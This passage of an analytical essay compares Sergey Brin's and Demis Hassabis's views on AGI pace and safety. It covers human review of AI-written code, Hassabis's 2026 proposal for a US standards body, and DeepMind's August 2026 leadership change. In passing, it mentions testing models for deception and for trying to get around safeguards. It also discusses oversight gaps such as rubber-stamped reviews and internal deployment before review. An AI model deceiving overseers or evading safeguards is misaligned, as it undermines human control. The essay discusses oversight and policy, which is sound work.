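Brin has never set out a full case for his approach, but his remarks suggest a reasonable one, which starts from the fact that AI is already useful and people are still in charge of it. Google's safety report on Argon is consistent with this. According to 凤凰网, AI agents write most of the code in Google's products, but a person has to review each change before it goes in. Kavukcuoglu has also said that Google will never fully give up human oversight (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

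But review takes time and understanding, and self-improvement makes both harder to maintain. A reviewer facing ten times as much code, written by a system that programs better than the reviewer does, may approve changes without fully understanding them. The rule would then protect much less, even if it were still in force.

A defender could also say that Brin is being honest when he admits that nobody knows what the world will look like after AGI, rather than promising a golden age or predicting a catastrophe. Hassabis, sitting next to him at I/O, agreed that the period after AGI was hard to predict.

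But someone who can't foresee the outcome can't rule out a terrible one, which is normally a reason to be more careful. Brin has instead urged Google to go faster. He did not argue in any of these appearances that rivals will build AGI anyway and that Google would handle it better, though many people in the industry reason this way.

Brin works on algorithms, and other people at Google work on safety, so the fact that he talks mostly about engineering doesn't necessarily mean he is careless about safety. There is no evidence here that he has cut or blocked safety work.

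This answer is incomplete because Brin has more influence than an ordinary engineer. He has a quarter of Alphabet's votes and, if Cai's source is right, a say in where its scarce computing power goes. Safety teams need computing power for their tests and time between one model and the next. Brin can affect how much of both they get, even if he never makes a decision about safety.

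## Where Brin and Demis Hassabis differ

Demis Hassabis wants to build AGI as much as Brin does. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. They differ mainly over the conditions in which AGI should arrive. Hassabis argues that the first systems have to be reliable and safe, and that developers won't have enough time to make them so unless companies and countries coordinate.

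### Hassabis's case for taking longer

Levin interviewed Hassabis at Stanford in May 2026, five months after interviewing Brin. Hassabis said that if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The best scientists would have criticised one another's ideas there and understood each step before taking the next. He guessed that AGI might then have come ten years later than it otherwise would (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

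Hassabis thinks the public would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have turned parts of the technology into specialised tools along the way. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind released about 200 million predicted structures for free, and Hassabis says three million researchers use them. But he also said there should be twenty successes like AlphaFold, and there aren't. AlphaFold was trained on some 150,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over fifty years, and few other fields have a collection like that. A ten-year wait might therefore have delayed more of the benefits than he allows.

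ChatGPT ended any such plan. Brin regrets that Google was too scared to release a chatbot first, while Hassabis regrets the race that chatbots set off. Hassabis told Levin he had been surprised by how well transformers handled language, and that this had created a commercial product companies could improve with engineering and money. He said the result was probably the most ferocious competition ever, with the rivalry between the United States and China on top.

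Hassabis calls the AI race a prisoners' dilemma. If two laboratories each spend three more months testing a new model, neither loses ground. If only one does, the other takes its customers. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever the other chooses, and both end up doing less testing than they wanted. By this reasoning, a careful laboratory can't solve the problem by holding back alone. It needs a rule that also binds its rivals. Brin, by contrast, has described the companies as leapfrogging and inspiring each other.

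### Their answers at I/O

The I/O session in May 2025 offers the fairest comparison, because Kantrowitz put several questions to both men. He asked whether a single company would reach AGI and end the race. Brin answered first and talked about who would reach AGI first and how soon others would follow. Hassabis agreed that some organisations would probably get there first, then added, unprompted, that it was important for those first systems to be "built reliably and safely", according to The Singju Post.

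He also said the first systems matter because, if they were safe, developers could use them to produce many more, including personal AGIs, all with a safe design "sort of provably underneath them". He did not say how anyone would prove the design safe. The plan also depends on the first safe system keeping its lead. If several companies reach AGI at about the same time, as Brin thought possible, one company's safe design would not make the others' systems safe. Brin's forecast, if correct, therefore strengthens the case for coordination.

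Asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said "just after". Brin joked that he could ask for it but Hassabis had to deliver it. Their answers were close, and they were using different definitions of AGI. Brin had just called AGI a spectrum, which would let a company claim it fairly early. Hassabis set aside the common test of whether a system can do what about 90% of people can do, which he called "typical human intelligence". His own test was whether a system could match the best minds in history, and he thought that might take one or two more breakthroughs. For example, he said AI could not yet propose a new theory in physics. A stricter test should produce a later date, so the two men may not disagree about how fast AI is improving.

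Hassabis's predicted date has stayed roughly the same. Earlier in the same session he had put AGI five to ten years away, and in May 2026 he told Levin it would come around 2030, give or take a year.

Kantrowitz asked only Hassabis about causing an intelligence explosion. The question came from a headline about AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that designs better algorithms and had helped improve the training of language models. Hassabis replied, "No, not an uncontrolled one." He said a self-improvement loop could speed up progress and that DeepMind had already seen one in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go in less than a day. But those games have fixed rules, and he thought it remained to be seen whether the method would work in the much messier real world.

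Hassabis's laboratory was already working on self-improvement, and he objects to losing control of it. Brin has also pushed for self-improvement and has never said he wanted it uncontrolled. The difference is that Hassabis mentions control when he discusses the subject and Brin generally doesn't. That is some evidence of what each man has in mind, though Kantrowitz practically invited a reassuring answer by using the phrase "intelligence explosion".

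### The July 2026 proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis wrote that people could handle the technical risks of AI, but only with enough "time and space", and that the field was not giving itself either. He asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable models, similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight.

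The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as frontier-class. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Examiners would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tried to get around its safeguards, or showed signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own secret ones so that laboratories couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories "if deemed necessary".

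Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) called the essay a personal manifesto and reported that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and rival laboratories. He wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year. He told Axios that, within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber abilities and even graver biological and nuclear ones. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, quickly endorsed the idea, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

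The proposal is weakest at slowing the race. A 30-day review delays each model by up to a month but doesn't reduce how many a company can release, because reviews can overlap. With Google's four Gemini 4 launches that autumn, examiners would have had several models to review at once. Only the slowdown clause would change the pace, and Hassabis did not say what would trigger it.

Review before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap if AI is helping to build its successors, since a laboratory could use a dangerous model for months before submitting anything for review. Hassabis wrote that the world would need safeguards to keep control of "recursively self-improving systems", but his timetable starts from the release date. Amodei's plan of November 2026 addresses the gap more directly by proposing that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using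 a new model to help develop the next one.

Hassabis wants the same rules for every frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Open models would also be hard to hold to those rules, because a foreign developer with no business in the United States could publish its model's weights without a review, and people could download them anyway. Hassabis recognised that the American body would be only a start, and hoped it would lead to shared international standards.

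### Support for slowing down

Hassabis had spoken in favour of a slower pace before he published the plan. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said it might be good to go slightly slower "so that we can get this right societally". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that in another session, when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so". Because nobody expects every country to join, that answer commits Google to nothing.

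Hassabis was more specific in September, when he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it came out. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct", he wrote, in a post that *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes in full. Because Amodei had proposed a plan, Hassabis was agreeing to more than a principle, although he did not commit to any of the details.

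On 30 November, Hassabis backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments to get the balance right, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). By then the laboratories had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

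In the Argon video, Brin praised his teams' speed, which doesn't directly contradict Hassabis's call for a slower industry. By the prisoners' dilemma argument, one person could consistently want the whole industry to slow down while enjoying their own company's speed. Still, only Hassabis has publicly asked for rules that would bind Google.

### Hassabis as a competitor

Hassabis, like Brin, favors moving fast. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*, he says, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." He has praised Brin's return and has said that DeepMind sped up by working like a startup. He told Levin that the race was "pretty life or death" for the companies in it, and he led one of them for the first three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

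They also agree on much of the engineering. At I/O, Hassabis said a laboratory should scale its existing methods as far as possible while looking for the next one, which might improve results tenfold. Brin agreed that progress takes both, though he guessed that algorithms would matter more. Neither argued for less compute, and Hassabis said Google would need many more data centres, partly because so many people wanted to use its models.

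Their jobs explain some of the remaining difference. Brin told the I/O audience that he enjoyed the luxury of staying deep in the technical details because "guys like Demis are minding the shop". As the head of a laboratory, Hassabis has to answer to governments and reporters, who ask about safety. Brin works as an engineer with no executive post, and the questions he got that day were about algorithms and his own career.

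Brin's remark may have overstated Hassabis's role, however. Two of Cai's sources said Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting it started in 2023. If so, they were already doing much of the managing when Brin spoke.

Their jobs don't explain why Hassabis raised safety unprompted when both men answered a question about who would reach AGI first. He has also proposed a regulator, which his job did not require. This suggests that he gives safety more weight in public than Brin does, but it is much harder to know whether the two disagree in private.

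### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, three weeks after Hassabis published his safety proposal, he and Pichai announced that he would stop running Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chair and took a new post as Alphabet's chief scientist, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over the laboratory. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called this the biggest change of AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Altman in 2023.

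The company says Hassabis moved because AGI was near. He gave that reason in a memo to staff, and Pichai wrote that they had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI", according to a news report carried by Euronext. Three people who knew about a staff meeting the next day told Cai that Hassabis spoke there about AI's effects on science and society, which would be the focus of his new job.

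This account fits what Hassabis did next, since he kept campaigning for coordination. But it doesn't show that safety gained influence inside Google. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. Neither memo, as quoted, gives the chair power to delay a model.

Reuters' sources gave a more commercial account. Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025 to build Gemini into the company's products, and Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California. Four people said he then became the central figure in Gemini's direction while some other DeepMind leaders lost influence. One said he had Brin's backing. Cai reports that backing as part of Kavukcuoglu's rise over those months, so it isn't direct evidence that Brin chose him to succeed Hassabis or wanted Hassabis to leave.

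Two sources said that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at the same staff meeting that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into corporate Google. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's original technical leads, left to found a startup. Some people who reported to the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects. Cai sees these changes as a further loss of independence for DeepMind, which Google has been drawing closer for years.

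The staff worries that Cai describes were about commercial pressure on research. Cai doesn't report that safety teams moved, shrank or lost influence over releases, though a less independent laboratory may find it harder to hold back a product for safety reasons. Cai also mentions earlier Reuters reporting that Hassabis had resisted some efforts to bring in revenue. That resistance isn't evidence of caution about AI, because he may have been protecting scientific research, and his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

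Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the August shake-up meant little because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources support part of this, saying that he had overseen model development for more than a year. But the change removed Hassabis, the leader who had most publicly asked for time, from the post with formal authority over the laboratory. He was still chair and chief scientist on 2 December, but when he backed Amodei's slowdown in September, he was no longer the person who would have to carry it out at Google DeepMind.
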